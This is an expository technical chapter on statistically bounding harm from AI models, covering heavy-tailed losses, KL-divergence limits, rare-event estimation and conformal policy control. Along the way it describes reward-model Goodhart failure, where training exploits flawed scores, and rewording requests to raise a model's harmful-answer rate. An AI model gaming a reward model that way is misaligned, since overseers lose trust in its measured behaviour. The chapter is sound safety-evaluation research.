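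Temperature affects how sharply the probability of complying changes. Let z be the difference between the model's internal scores for refusing and complying. At temperature T, the probability of complying is 1 / (1 + exp(z/T)), and the steepest slope of this curve is 1/(4T). The probability can therefore change by at most 0.25 per unit of z at a temperature of 1, 2.5 at 0.1, and 25 at 0.01. As the temperature approaches zero, the steepest slope grows without limit and the curve becomes a step. Averaging over many requests softens the step if the model switches between refusing and complying at different points for different requests, but has little effect if it switches at nearly the same point for all of them.

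But sampling may increase harm. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), raising the temperature always made Llama-based models more harmful on average, though it had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones. A developer who samples to get a smoother policy may therefore start closer to the harm limit.

### Adding noise to the weights

Smoothness in the weights is possible too, if the developer is willing to run a noisy model. Chen and colleagues add fresh random noise to every weight before using the model, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For any score between 0 and 1, the average over the noise then has a Lipschitz constant of at most

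1 / (σ · √(2π))

per unit of straight-line distance between the weights, even if the original model jumps. This follows from the total variation bound with B = 1. Each version of the model is now a cloud of possible weights, and two clouds with nearby centres overlap almost completely.

The constant is too large to certify much. With σ = 0.003, the value Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B, it is about 133, so if harm may rise by 0.06, the weights can move by only 0.00045. The smallest fine-tuning run they list moved the weights by 0.071, and ordinary runs on a set of general instructions moved them by 0.25 and 3.14. They also prove a tighter bound, but by their figures its guaranteed region extends only to about 0.01, so every run they list ends outside it. An appendix gives σ as 0.03, but even then the simple bound would let harm rise by 0.94 over the run that moved the weights least.

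More noise would allow longer steps, but it also damages the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating a limit on harm for a whole region of weights, without assuming that harm is smooth. A later section explains how.

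## What happens when harm is heavy-tailed?

Hoeffding's inequality and the total variation bound both require harm to have a known maximum. The harm from an AI agent that trades or places orders may have no obvious maximum. Suppose that such an agent usually costs its owner nothing, but loses a million units of money in one case in a million. Its average harm is 1 unit per case. If the developer runs 10,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that none shows a loss and the measured average is zero. In the other 1% of batches, there is usually a single loss and the measured average is 100.

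*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If a sum of values from such a distribution is large, the cause is most likely one extreme value rather than several fairly large ones. A loss of either zero or a million has a maximum, so it isn't heavy-tailed by this definition, but a developer who doesn't know that maximum has the same problem.

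### Extreme readings and extreme losses

Heavy tails can come from the measurement or from the harm itself. Suppose a robot's true tracking error is 0.05, but a faulty sensor occasionally reports 40. The developer can safely ignore the 40 because it comes from the sensor fault and not from the robot's behaviour. But if an agent actually loses a million units, ignoring that result removes almost all of the harm the average is meant to measure.

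Tokmak and colleagues note in their work on noise models that network delays and radar readings can produce heavy-tailed noise. *Bayesian Optimization under Heavy-tailed Payoffs* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2019) gives the examples of price movements and insurance data, which are closer to heavy-tailed harm. The formulas represent a test result as the true average plus a deviation in both cases, so they don't distinguish noise from harm. A method that works well for noise can therefore give false reassurance about harm.

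### Why clean tests cannot bound an unlimited loss

In 1956 the statisticians Bahadur and Savage proved that no useful upper confidence bound on an average exists without some restriction on the distribution's tails. *Median Regularity and Honest Inference* (2022) gives the population mean as an example of a quantity with no non-trivial confidence interval for a finite sample.

Suppose a developer had a method whose upper bound on average harm was correct at least 99.9% of the time for every distribution of harm with a finite average. For any model and any number K, however large, there could be a second model that behaves identically, except that with probability p a case causes an extra loss of K/p. The second model's average harm is at least K, so the method must return a bound of at least K in at least 99.9% of test runs on that model.

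But n tests of the two models give the same results with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches 1 as p shrinks. The method must therefore return at least K in 99.9% of runs on the first model too. Since this holds for every K, the bound on the first model must be infinite in at least 99.9% of runs, however safe that model is. Running more tests doesn't help, because the same argument works for any n if p is small enough.

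A known finite range for harm avoids the problem of heavy tails, as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) points out. Knowing only that harm is never negative is not enough, and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists Hoeffding's and Bernstein's bounds among those that require more.

If harm is never negative, a developer can still use tests to reject a model. By Markov's inequality, if expected harm per test is at most h, the average harm over a batch of tests reaches h/δ with probability at most δ. With h = 0.10 and δ = 0.001, that threshold is 100. A single loss of a million in 10,000 tests brings the average to 100 even if every other test is harmless. One disaster can therefore show that the model is unsafe, but clean tests cannot establish its safety, however many the developer runs.

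The developer can also put a maximum on harm by changing the system. If the agent can't spend more than 1,000 units on any order, and this is the most it can lose, the 34,500 tests from the earlier examples bound its average loss to within 10 units. Capping only the recorded score doesn't limit the actual harm. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent whose rewards are clipped to a fixed range, so it has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

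### What an assumption about the tail buys

If the developer can't cap harm, they can assume a limit on how heavy its tail is. The usual assumption is that, for some α between 0 and 1, the *(1+α)-th moment*, which is the average of harm raised to the power 1 + α, is at most a known number M. At α = 1, this limits the average of squared harm, and smaller values of α allow heavier tails. *Can we have it all?* (2025) constructs confidence intervals for averages from such conditions and describes the conditions as necessary to avoid the Bahadur–Savage result.

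With n tests, the best possible error then falls in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)). To halve the error, the developer needs 2^((1+α)/α) times as many tests:

| α | Tests needed to halve the error | Tests needed to cut it to a tenth | Error term with 34,500 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many | 14 |
| 0.25 | 32 times as many | 100,000 times as many | 44 |

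The last column assumes δ = 0.001 and M = 100^(1+α), which is the moment of a loss that always equals 100.

The error terms come from *truncation*, which counts every result above some level b as zero before taking the average. This makes the average too low, but by a limited amount. Whenever harm X exceeds b, (X/b)^α is greater than 1, so

average of X over the cases above b ≤ average of X · (X/b)^α ≤ M · b^(−α),

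where cases below b count as zero. The remaining values lie between 0 and b, and the average of their squares is at most M · b^(1−α). A version of Bernstein's inequality for non-negative quantities then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

H ≤ truncated average + M · b^(−α) + √( 2M · b^(1−α) · ln(1/δ) / n ).

Raising b reduces the leftover bias in the middle term but increases the statistical error in the last one. Setting b = (Mn / ln(1/δ))^(1/(1+α)) balances them and gives the rate above. At α = 1 in the table, b is about 7,070, the bias term is 1.4 and the statistical error is 2.0.

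To use *median-of-means*, the developer splits the n tests into k equal groups, averages the harm in each group and takes the median of those averages. This doesn't require a truncation level. A single disaster affects only one group's average, so it barely moves the median. If harm has standard deviation σ, each group's average lies within 2σ√(k/n) of the true average with probability at least 3/4, by Chebyshev's inequality. The median can fall outside that range only if at least half of the group averages do, which has a probability of at most exp(−k/8).

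For δ = 0.001, 56 groups are enough for median-of-means. With σ = 100 and 34,500 tests, the error is then about 8.1, compared with 17 from Chebyshev's inequality applied to the plain average and 3.4 from truncation. Median-of-means has a larger error than truncation here, but the developer can compute the estimate without knowing M and needs σ only for the error term.

Both methods reduce the influence of the worst results, which makes them risky for estimating harm. If one of the 34,500 tests shows a loss of a million, truncation counts it as zero and the bias term has to account for it, which is valid only if M is right. With α = 1 and M = 10,000, the chance of seeing even one loss that large is at most about 1 in 2,900, so a developer who sees one should conclude that M is probably wrong instead of trusting the truncated average.

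The agent from the start of this section has a second moment of a million, so M = 10,000 would exclude it. With the correct M, 10,000 clean tests would give a valid upper bound of about 63, but this is too far above the true average of 1 to be much use.

M and α are also hard to estimate from tests, because one unseen disaster can change a moment even more than it changes the average. One approach is to fit a curve called a generalised Pareto distribution to the results above a high threshold. Its shape parameter ξ measures how heavy the tail is. Moments of order below 1/ξ are finite, so an estimate of ξ = 0.8 would suggest an α below 0.25. But *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can produce false positives and proposes a protocol for detecting them.

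### Gaussian processes with heavy-tailed results

The confidence multiplier β from the earlier sections assumes sub-Gaussian noise, so SafeOpt's intervals may be too narrow if the results have heavy tails. Chowdhury and Gopalan replaced this assumption with a limit M on the (1+α)-th moment of each result. In round t, their simplest algorithm counts any result above

b = M^(1/(1+α)) · t^(1/(2(1+α)))

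as zero before fitting the Gaussian process. To allow for the resulting bias, it also multiplies the noise part of β by b. At α = 1, b grows with the fourth root of t, so by round 10,000 this factor is ten times its initial value.

With this way of truncating, the average shortfall from the best setting at α = 1 falls only as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, ignoring slower-growing factors, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. Chowdhury and Gopalan also prove that, for the kernel used in the earlier sections, no algorithm's average shortfall can fall faster than T^(−α/(1+α)), the same rate as for estimating a single average. Their more complicated algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It approximates the kernel with a finite list of features and truncates the results separately along each one.

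Neither algorithm has a harm limit, so either may run any setting. A developer could use the algorithms' confidence intervals in the expansion step, since the safety proof requires only valid upper bounds. But the intervals still depend on M and on the norm bound B.

Tokmak and colleagues do include a safety constraint. Their scenario method assumes that the developer can draw random samples from the noise distribution, for example with a simulator. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

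1. It draws a batch of simulated measurement errors.
2. It takes the largest one, ignoring its sign, as a bound on that round's real error.
3. It combines the bounds from all the rounds so far into β, which is the norm of the harm function plus a multiple of √(ē₁² + … + ēₜ²), where ēₜ is the bound for round t.
4. It approves new settings and chooses the next test much as SafeOpt does.

The batch must be large enough to give high confidence that the real error has at most a probability ν of exceeding the bound. The experiments used ν = 0.1. With one harm measure, the batch then needs 71 simulated errors in the first round and 171 in round 200. The method also works if the noise varies from one setting to another.

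In an artificial example, the noise followed a Student's t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, multiplied by a fifth of the setting's value. The scenario method stayed safe, while a standard algorithm broke the limit. But the standard algorithm assumed R = 0.00001, and at a setting of 0.5 the noise scale was 10,000 times that. An R this wrong would be dangerous with normal noise too, so the comparison is little evidence about tails. The researchers also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm over 200 rounds without a violation, but that experiment assumed normally distributed noise.

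The theorem states that all the intervals are valid with probability at least 1 − ν, apart from a small allowance for unlucky simulations. The printed proof doesn't support this. It shows that each round's error exceeds its bound with probability at most ν, then treats the bounds for all t rounds as if they held together with probability 1 − ν. Adding up the failure probabilities gives only 1 − tν, which guarantees nothing from the tenth round onwards if ν = 0.1.

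The intervals may still hold in practice. β depends on the combined size of all the errors, so it can still be large enough even if one bound is slightly too low. With very heavy tails, though, a single error can outweigh all the others.

The developer can repair the proof by dividing ν among the rounds. With 200 rounds, each has a failure probability of 0.0005 and needs up to about 36,000 simulated errors. The extra simulation takes little compute, but the largest of 36,000 errors tends to be larger than the largest of 171. If the probability of an error above t falls as t^(−2), the largest error is typically about 14 times as large, and β grows accordingly.

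There is also no general proof that the search finishes in finite time, because β might grow too quickly. For heavy-tailed harm, however, the main difficulty is sampling from the right distribution. An engineer may be able to record thousands of errors from a sensor, but a developer who could simulate an agent's disasters at the right frequency would already know most of what the tests are meant to reveal.

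### When a small change in the model adds a large harm

Developers who train a model on human ratings often penalise it for moving too far from the original. They usually measure this change by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy P and an original policy Q, it is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over the outputs y that P produces. It is zero if the policies are identical. If harm is heavy-tailed, a model can have a small KL divergence from a safe policy and still be much less safe.

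Suppose that under the safe policy the probability of harm above t is t^(−2) for every t ≥ 1. Average harm is then 2. Losses above a million have a probability of 10^(−12), so the developer will almost certainly never see one. Now suppose that a new policy produces them with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

0.001 · ln(0.001 / 10^(−12)) + 0.999 · ln(0.999 / (1 − 10^(−12))) ≈ 0.020.

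A loss above a million averages two million under this distribution, so the new policy's average harm is about 2,002. Moving the extra weight further out makes the divergence even smaller while average harm stays the same:

| Extra weight on losses above | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| a million | 0.001 | 0.020 | 2,002 |
| a billion | 0.000001 | 0.000027 | 2,002 |
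| a trillion | 0.000000001 | 0.00000003 | 2,002 |

The KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities. In the first row, the new policy makes the disasters a billion times more likely, but the logarithm of a billion is only about 21, and the formula multiplies it by 0.001. A limit on the ratio itself, covered in the next section, would exclude this policy.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for reward instead of harm. For any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution whose average is as high as you like and whose KL divergence from it is as close to zero as you like. They extend the proof to models that write one token at a time, provided the reward depends only on the finished text.

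They also prove that with light tails, the change in the average approaches zero as the divergence does. For example, if harm under the safe policy were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, average harm could rise by at most 0.2 at a KL divergence of 0.020. If harm could never exceed 1, the total variation bound would limit the rise in the table's first row to 0.001.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" is mainly about reward models that sometimes give far too high a score. Training could then raise the score enormously without making the answers any better. The paper names this failure after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

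They examined two open reward models to see whether this is likely in practice. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the original model but gain less than 0.03 in reward. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

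These results are reassuring about those two reward models, but they don't apply to harm in the world, because a reward model's scores can be light-tailed even when the losses from an agent's trades are heavy-tailed.

### Limits on something other than the average

Because the average is hard to bound, a developer could instead limit the share of cases above a severity threshold, as Entesari and Fazlyab proposed. This limit requires no assumption about tails, but it doesn't account for how far losses exceed the threshold.

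A *quantile*, known in finance as *value at risk*, is the level of harm that at most a chosen share of cases exceed. For the 99th percentile, that share is 1%. The developer can put an upper bound on a quantile without knowing anything about the tail. After 688 tests, the number needed in an earlier example to certify a rate below 1%, the largest harm observed is at or above the 99th percentile with a probability of more than 99.9%. But the 99th percentile also doesn't measure how bad the worst 1% of cases are. For example, it is zero for the agent that occasionally loses a million.

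*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For the same agent, CVaR is 100, while the overall average is 1. CVaR is a better measure of disasters than the mean, but it is no easier to certify. The average of the worst cases can't be lower than the average of all cases, so any valid upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on the mean. The Bahadur–Savage result therefore rules out a useful upper bound on CVaR unless the developer restricts the tail. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which certifies claims about CVaR, assumes a bounded loss for this kind of reason.

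There is also less data, since only 345 of 34,500 tests fall in the worst 1%. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on approving AI agents for use in companies, requires an upper confidence bound on CVaR, not just an estimate. The developer must choose the loss function, the size of the tail, the limit and the confidence level before looking at the results. If there are too few tail cases for a precise bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the developer may not relax the limit to get a pass.

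Another option is to compare the new policy with one already accepted as safe. *First-order stochastic dominance* requires that, for every level of harm, the new policy is no more likely than the old one to exceed it. If so, the new policy's average harm, quantiles and CVaR are all no worse, even if nobody can calculate the averages.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, use this idea to train language models. Their method compares the harm scores of the two policies quantile by quantile and adds up the improvements, and it can give extra weight to the worst cases. They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of several weightings. A model called a cost model, which had also supplied the harm scores for training, judged how many of the answers were safe:

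| Training method | Answers judged safe |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% |
| Limit on average harm | 93% |
| Dominance, all quantiles weighted equally | 92% |
| Dominance, weight on one quantile | 88% |
| Dominance, weight on the worst cases (CVaR) | 97% |

The CVaR version reduced harm in the worst cases, but its average harm score was higher than that of the model trained with a limit on average harm. In a separate test on harmful requests from outside the training data, a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated the CVaR version less harmful on 28.6% of requests, more harmful on 24.9% and equal on the rest. Those shares varied by 7 or 8 percentage points between training runs, so this is hardly an improvement.

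The training rule doesn't enforce dominance. It requires the total improvement to reach a set amount but doesn't subtract any deterioration, so a policy could pass by improving in ordinary cases even if it got worse in the worst 0.1%. The theoretical guarantee applies only when no quantile has got worse. Chittepu and colleagues report that such deteriorations typically approach zero as training proceeds, but nobody can use samples to check this for outputs more harmful than the worst one observed.

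### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Plain sampling needs many tests to certify a very low rate of severe harm, so researchers have recently proposed several methods for estimating such rates in language models with far fewer samples.

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, steering the model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the steered model would. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers.

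The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same accuracy. It could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 plain samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

The weights can be heavy-tailed too. If the steered model hardly ever writes some harmful answer that the original model writes more often, that answer gets a very large weight when it does appear. Most samples will miss it, so most estimates will be too low. To reduce this risk, Angell and colleagues mix the two models' probabilities and can switch to the original model after a chosen number of tokens. With an equal mixture for the first ten tokens and the original model after that, no weight can exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This maximum makes a confidence bound possible, though Hoeffding's inequality would give a very wide one.

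They also found that the rate of harmful answers to one request is a poor guide to the rate for similar requests. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful answers from about one in a million to 19%. A developer who certifies a low rate for a fixed list of requests has therefore not certified it for other phrasings of them.

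Jones and colleagues use a small test set to forecast the worst request in a large deployment. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model produces the harmful output and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 900 test requests, 86% of their misuse forecasts for 90,000 requests were within a factor of ten of the true value.

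Across all the test sizes tried, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. The forecasts are useful for planning, but a confidence bound for approval might allow an underestimate only 0.1% of the time. The forecasts also assume that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones. Attackers who adapt to the model can easily make that assumption false.

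Some methods don't need a steered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to turn harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead searches the model's internal activations, and stresses that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

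These methods are all hard to check for very rare outputs, where they would be most useful, because plain sampling can't supply the true rate. Eshra and colleagues tested their estimator on ten open models, and its estimates closely matched direct sampling wherever they could do both. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer outputs.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible answers, concentrating on branches that look likely to become harmful, and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. The total can never exceed the true probability, even if the algorithm searches badly.

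In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, a search that generated only 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 6 in 10 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, and its 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 4.9%. Across experiments, the upper ends of such intervals ranged from about 4% to 28%. If the lower bound exceeds the harm limit, the developer can reject the policy with certainty, but a tiny lower bound doesn't justify approving it, because the search may have missed most of the harmful answers.

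## Can data from a safe policy limit how far a new one departs from it?

The last section described a policy that stayed close to a safe one in KL divergence while making huge losses a billion times more likely. A limit on the *likelihood ratio* rules this out. The ratio is the probability that the new policy gives an output, divided by the probability that the safe policy gives it. If no ratio exceeds 5 and harm is never negative, the new policy's average harm is at most five times the safe policy's.

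The ratio also lets a developer estimate a new policy's harm from outputs the safe policy has already produced, without assuming anything about how harm varies from one behaviour to another.

### Reweighting old outputs

Suppose the safe policy π₀ gives a dangerous dose in 2% of its answers and the new policy π would give the same answers 6% of the time. Each dangerous answer in the old data should then count three times. In general,

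H(π) = average of [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] · ℓ(x, y) over inputs x and over the outputs y that π₀ produces.

This is *importance weighting*, which also underlies the steered-model estimates in the last section. Each output is weighted in the average by its probability under π₀, so multiplying by the ratio cancels that probability and leaves the one under π. Unlike the total variation bound, the formula uses the actual harm scores, so it doesn't count every change of wording as a possible disaster.

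The developer must be able to calculate both probabilities, which is easy with access to the two models. The safe policy must also have some chance of producing every output that the new one can produce. A safe policy that always picks its most likely token fails this condition, because every other output has a probability of zero.

As with the steered-model estimates, large ratios make the estimate too low in most samples, even though it is right on average. Suppose the safe policy gives a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 times and the new policy gives it 10% of the time, a ratio of 10,000. A set of 10,000 old outputs has about a 90% chance of missing that answer, in which case the estimate is zero. If the answer appears once, the estimate is 100%.

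Long outputs make this worse because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new policy is 1% more likely than the safe policy to choose each of 2,000 tokens, the ratio for the answer is about 440 million.

### Why the boldest candidate is a biased choice

If a developer estimates the harm of several new policies and releases the most useful one that appears to be within the limit, the choice favours policies whose harm the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues connect this problem to the "optimizer's curse" from decision analysis, which arises even when each estimate is unbiased.

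Suppose the limit on harm is 0.05 and 20 candidate policies each have a true harm of 0.06. If the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, each candidate has a 16% chance of appearing safe. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one candidate appears safe is 97%, and the developer then releases a policy that exceeds the limit. Estimates from the same old outputs share some of their errors, which lowers the 97% figure but doesn't remove the bias.

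Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculate how much this kind of selection can cost. They study a rule that goes through m settings in a fixed order and takes the first one that looks safe on n test cases. If harm runs from 0 to 1 and the last setting is safe on average, expected harm exceeds the limit by at most an amount that grows with √(ln m / n):

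| Test cases | Largest excess, 100 settings | Largest excess, 200 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0061 |

Doubling the number of settings has little effect, but a limit of 0.05 means little if it can be exceeded by 0.056. The developer can compensate by aiming below the limit by the amount in the table, provided the last setting is also safe by that margin. They also prove that no better general rate is possible for this selection rule.

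### Allowing for the case nobody has seen

*Conformal risk control* makes the selection itself part of the calculation. Suppose a dial λ controls how strict a safety filter is, and harm lies between 0 and B. The developer scores n cases at every setting and chooses the least strict setting for which

(sum of the n harm scores + B) / (n + 1) ≤ h.

The added B stands for the next case, which the developer hasn't seen and so assumes to be as harmful as possible. With 999 cases, B = 1 and h = 0.05, a setting passes if at most 49 cases are harmful. Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.001 could not approve any setting with 999 cases, because its error term alone is 0.059, which is above h. But the conformal guarantee is weaker, because it limits only the expected harm of the next case, averaged over all the sets of cases the developer might have drawn.

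The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who already knows the next case and chooses the least strict setting at which the average harm across all n + 1 cases is at most h. If the cases come in random order, the next one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected harm at that setting is at most h. The real developer uses B in place of the unknown score and therefore chooses a setting that is at least as strict. If a stricter filter never increases harm, the expected harm at the real developer's setting is also at most h.

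That last condition often fails. Suppose a filter removes medical claims that the model scores below a confidence threshold, and harm is the share of the remaining claims that are false. If an answer contains a true claim scored 0.6 and a false one scored 0.9, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 removes only the true claim, and harm rises from 50% to 100%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that, without the condition, expected harm can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the developer chose.

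Prinster and colleagues therefore reverse the search. They start with the strictest setting, relax it gradually and stop at the first failure, even if some looser setting would pass. This alone isn't enough. In a three-case example they construct, expected harm is still 1.5 times the limit. They guarantee that expected harm is at most h + Kε, where K is a Lipschitz constant for harm as the setting changes and ε measures how far the chosen setting moves, on average, when one case replaces another.

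*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) also relies on such stability. If measured harm crosses the limit steeply and stays well above it at every less strict setting, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n. But this result also requires a Lipschitz constant for harm, which a developer usually doesn't know.

### Capping the ratio

*Conformal policy control*, the main method that Prinster and colleagues propose, avoids this requirement by putting the dial on the policy. The dial is a cap β on the likelihood ratio (unrelated to the confidence multiplier β in earlier sections). The procedure is as follows:

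1. **Collect.** Run the safe policy π₀ and score its outputs for harm. Keep some of these outputs for calibration, separate from any used to train the new policy π.
2. **Cap.** For a given β, replace the new policy's probability for each output with the smaller of π(y | x) and β · π₀(y | x).
3. **Renormalise.** Divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The result is the capped policy.
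4. **Weight.** Give each calibration output a weight wᵢ, which is its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. Let w_max be the largest weight that any output could have.
5. **Check.** Calculate the weighted harm, with an allowance for the unseen case, and require (w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ + w_max · B) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ h.
6. **Raise.** Start with a β so small that the capped policy equals the safe one. Increase it until the check fails, and keep the last value that passed.
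7. **Sample.** Draw an output from the new policy and accept it with probability β · π₀(y | x) / π(y | x), or always if that exceeds 1. After a rejection, draw again.

Step 7 is *rejection sampling*, which produces outputs with exactly the capped policy's probabilities without calculating the total in step 3. The new policy writes drafts, but the rejected ones don't reach anyone. If the outputs are actions, the agent carries out only those it accepts.

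For example, suppose that patients keep asking one question and there are three possible answers. The safe policy says "see a doctor" 80% of the time, gives a correct dose 18% of the time and gives a dangerous dose 2% of the time. The new policy's figures are 20%, 60% and 20%. The ratios are therefore 0.25, 3.3 and 10, and the capped policies are:

| Cap β | "See a doctor" | Correct dose | Dangerous dose |
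|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (the safe policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 33% | 60% | 7% |
| 4 | 23% | 68% | 9% |
| 10 (the new policy) | 20% | 60% | 20% |

With a 10% limit on harm and perfect knowledge, the developer could raise β to 4.44. With 1,000 calibration outputs that match the safe policy's percentages exactly, the allowance for the unseen case caps β at 4.23, where true harm is 9.6%. With 100 outputs, it caps β at 2.22, where true harm is 6.9%.

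At a cap of 4, the capped policy gives more correct doses than the new policy, because the cap mostly removes the outputs whose probability the new policy raised most, which here are the dangerous ones. But if the new policy mainly increases good answers, the cap removes those first. Suppose the new policy's answers are 8% "see a doctor", 86% correct and 6% dangerous. Harm then rises from 2% to 7.1% at β = 1 and 8.8% at β = 3, before falling to 6% with no cap. Under a limit of 7%, the procedure stops at a β of about 0.93, where 63% of answers give a correct dose. The uncapped policy would have been within the limit and given a correct dose in 86% of answers.

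### What the guarantee says

With exact weights and a known maximum B, Prinster and colleagues prove that expected harm is at most

h + max(h, B − h) · ε.

ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one calibration case replaces another. With h = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the guarantee is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. If ε stayed the same, the developer could bring the guarantee back to 0.05 by setting the limit h to about 0.031.

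This formula contains no Lipschitz constant for harm. The proof instead requires the policy to change smoothly as β changes. If the developer raises β by 10%, the capped value for each output in step 2 rises by between 0% and 10%, and so does the total in step 3. The final probability is the capped value divided by the total, so it can change by a factor of at most 1.1 in either direction. This holds for any two policies, even if harm jumps from one output to the next, and the developer can check it because both policies are known.

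The stability ε is less certain because it depends on the data. In the medical example with 1,000 outputs, replacing one "see a doctor" with a dangerous dose lowers the chosen cap by about 5%, from 4.23 to 4.04. With 100 outputs, the same replacement lowers it from 2.22 to 1.10. Most replacements change the cap much less, so ε is smaller than these figures suggest, but a small calibration set with few harmful outputs still gives a weak guarantee.

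### How it performed

Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. The first tested the reversed search on a claim filter rather than a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered nearly 5,000 medical questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The limit on the average share of false claims ranged from 0.5% to 10%. Across 25 random splits of the data, the method stayed at or below every limit on average. It kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. One alternative, Learn Then Test, removed more claims partly because it offers a high-probability guarantee.

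In the second experiment, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It began with 48 records and chose ten more, one at a time, preferring those it was most uncertain about. The researchers labelled unusual records as more likely to be infeasible, with infeasibility standing in for harm. Policy control kept the rate of infeasible choices at the limit of 20% while prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control.

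The third is the closest to training a language model. A small model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens in an artificial task meant to resemble protein design. Certain pairs of neighbouring tokens made a sequence infeasible. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on feedback about its own proposals. Without policy control, the share of infeasible sequences soon rose above 80%. Policy control kept that share within the chosen limit while the scores still improved.

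Limits above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This helps with finding proteins, but few developers would call a policy safe if more than half its outputs could break the rules.

Another test compared the method with ordinary constrained optimisation on a two-dimensional problem with a violation limit of 40%. The ordinary method exceeded the limit at all three sampling temperatures tried. Adding policy control kept violations well below 40% and gave similar or better rewards.

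### Where the premises can fail

The allowance for the unseen case is proportional to B, the maximum possible harm, so the check can never pass if harm has no maximum. A very large maximum is almost as bad. If an agent could lose a million units, the allowance is still about 100 units per case after 10,000 harmless calibration cases with equal weights.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets. Suppose nine calibration sets in ten lead to a policy with a harm of 0.02, and the tenth leads to one with a harm of 0.32. The average harm is 0.05, which meets a limit of 0.05, but a developer who calibrates once can't tell whether they have the tenth set. Under a high-probability guarantee, the calibration set would lead to a policy that exceeds the limit with probability at most δ. Chittepu and colleagues' "No Solution Found" test has this kind of guarantee, but it can only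 accept or reject a finished model. Policy control can turn an unsafe model into one that meets the limit on average.

The guarantee doesn't cover each request separately, because harm is also averaged over inputs. Prinster and colleagues note that stronger guarantees need further assumptions or more cautious bounds.

As with the other methods, the inputs must also keep coming from the same population. The ratio corrects for changes in what the model writes but not in what users ask, so Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating when they occur.

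The theorem assumes exact weights, but the experiments used approximations. After several rounds, the calibration data come from several policies, each of which may depend on earlier results. Computing the exact weights then requires summing over every possible order of the data, and even 20 cases have more than two quintillion orders. The researchers instead treated all the earlier policies as a single mixture. They also estimated w_max as the largest weight in a sample, although an output outside the sample could have a larger one. The experiments suggest that these shortcuts work, but the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

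For a chatbot, the biggest obstacle may be the length of its answers. The 2,000-token answer described earlier had a ratio of 440 million, so with a cap of 4, rejection sampling would accept it about once in 110 million tries. Like the total variation bound, the method therefore seems best suited to short outputs, or to new policies that differ very little from the safe one.

### Accepting a fixed share of violations

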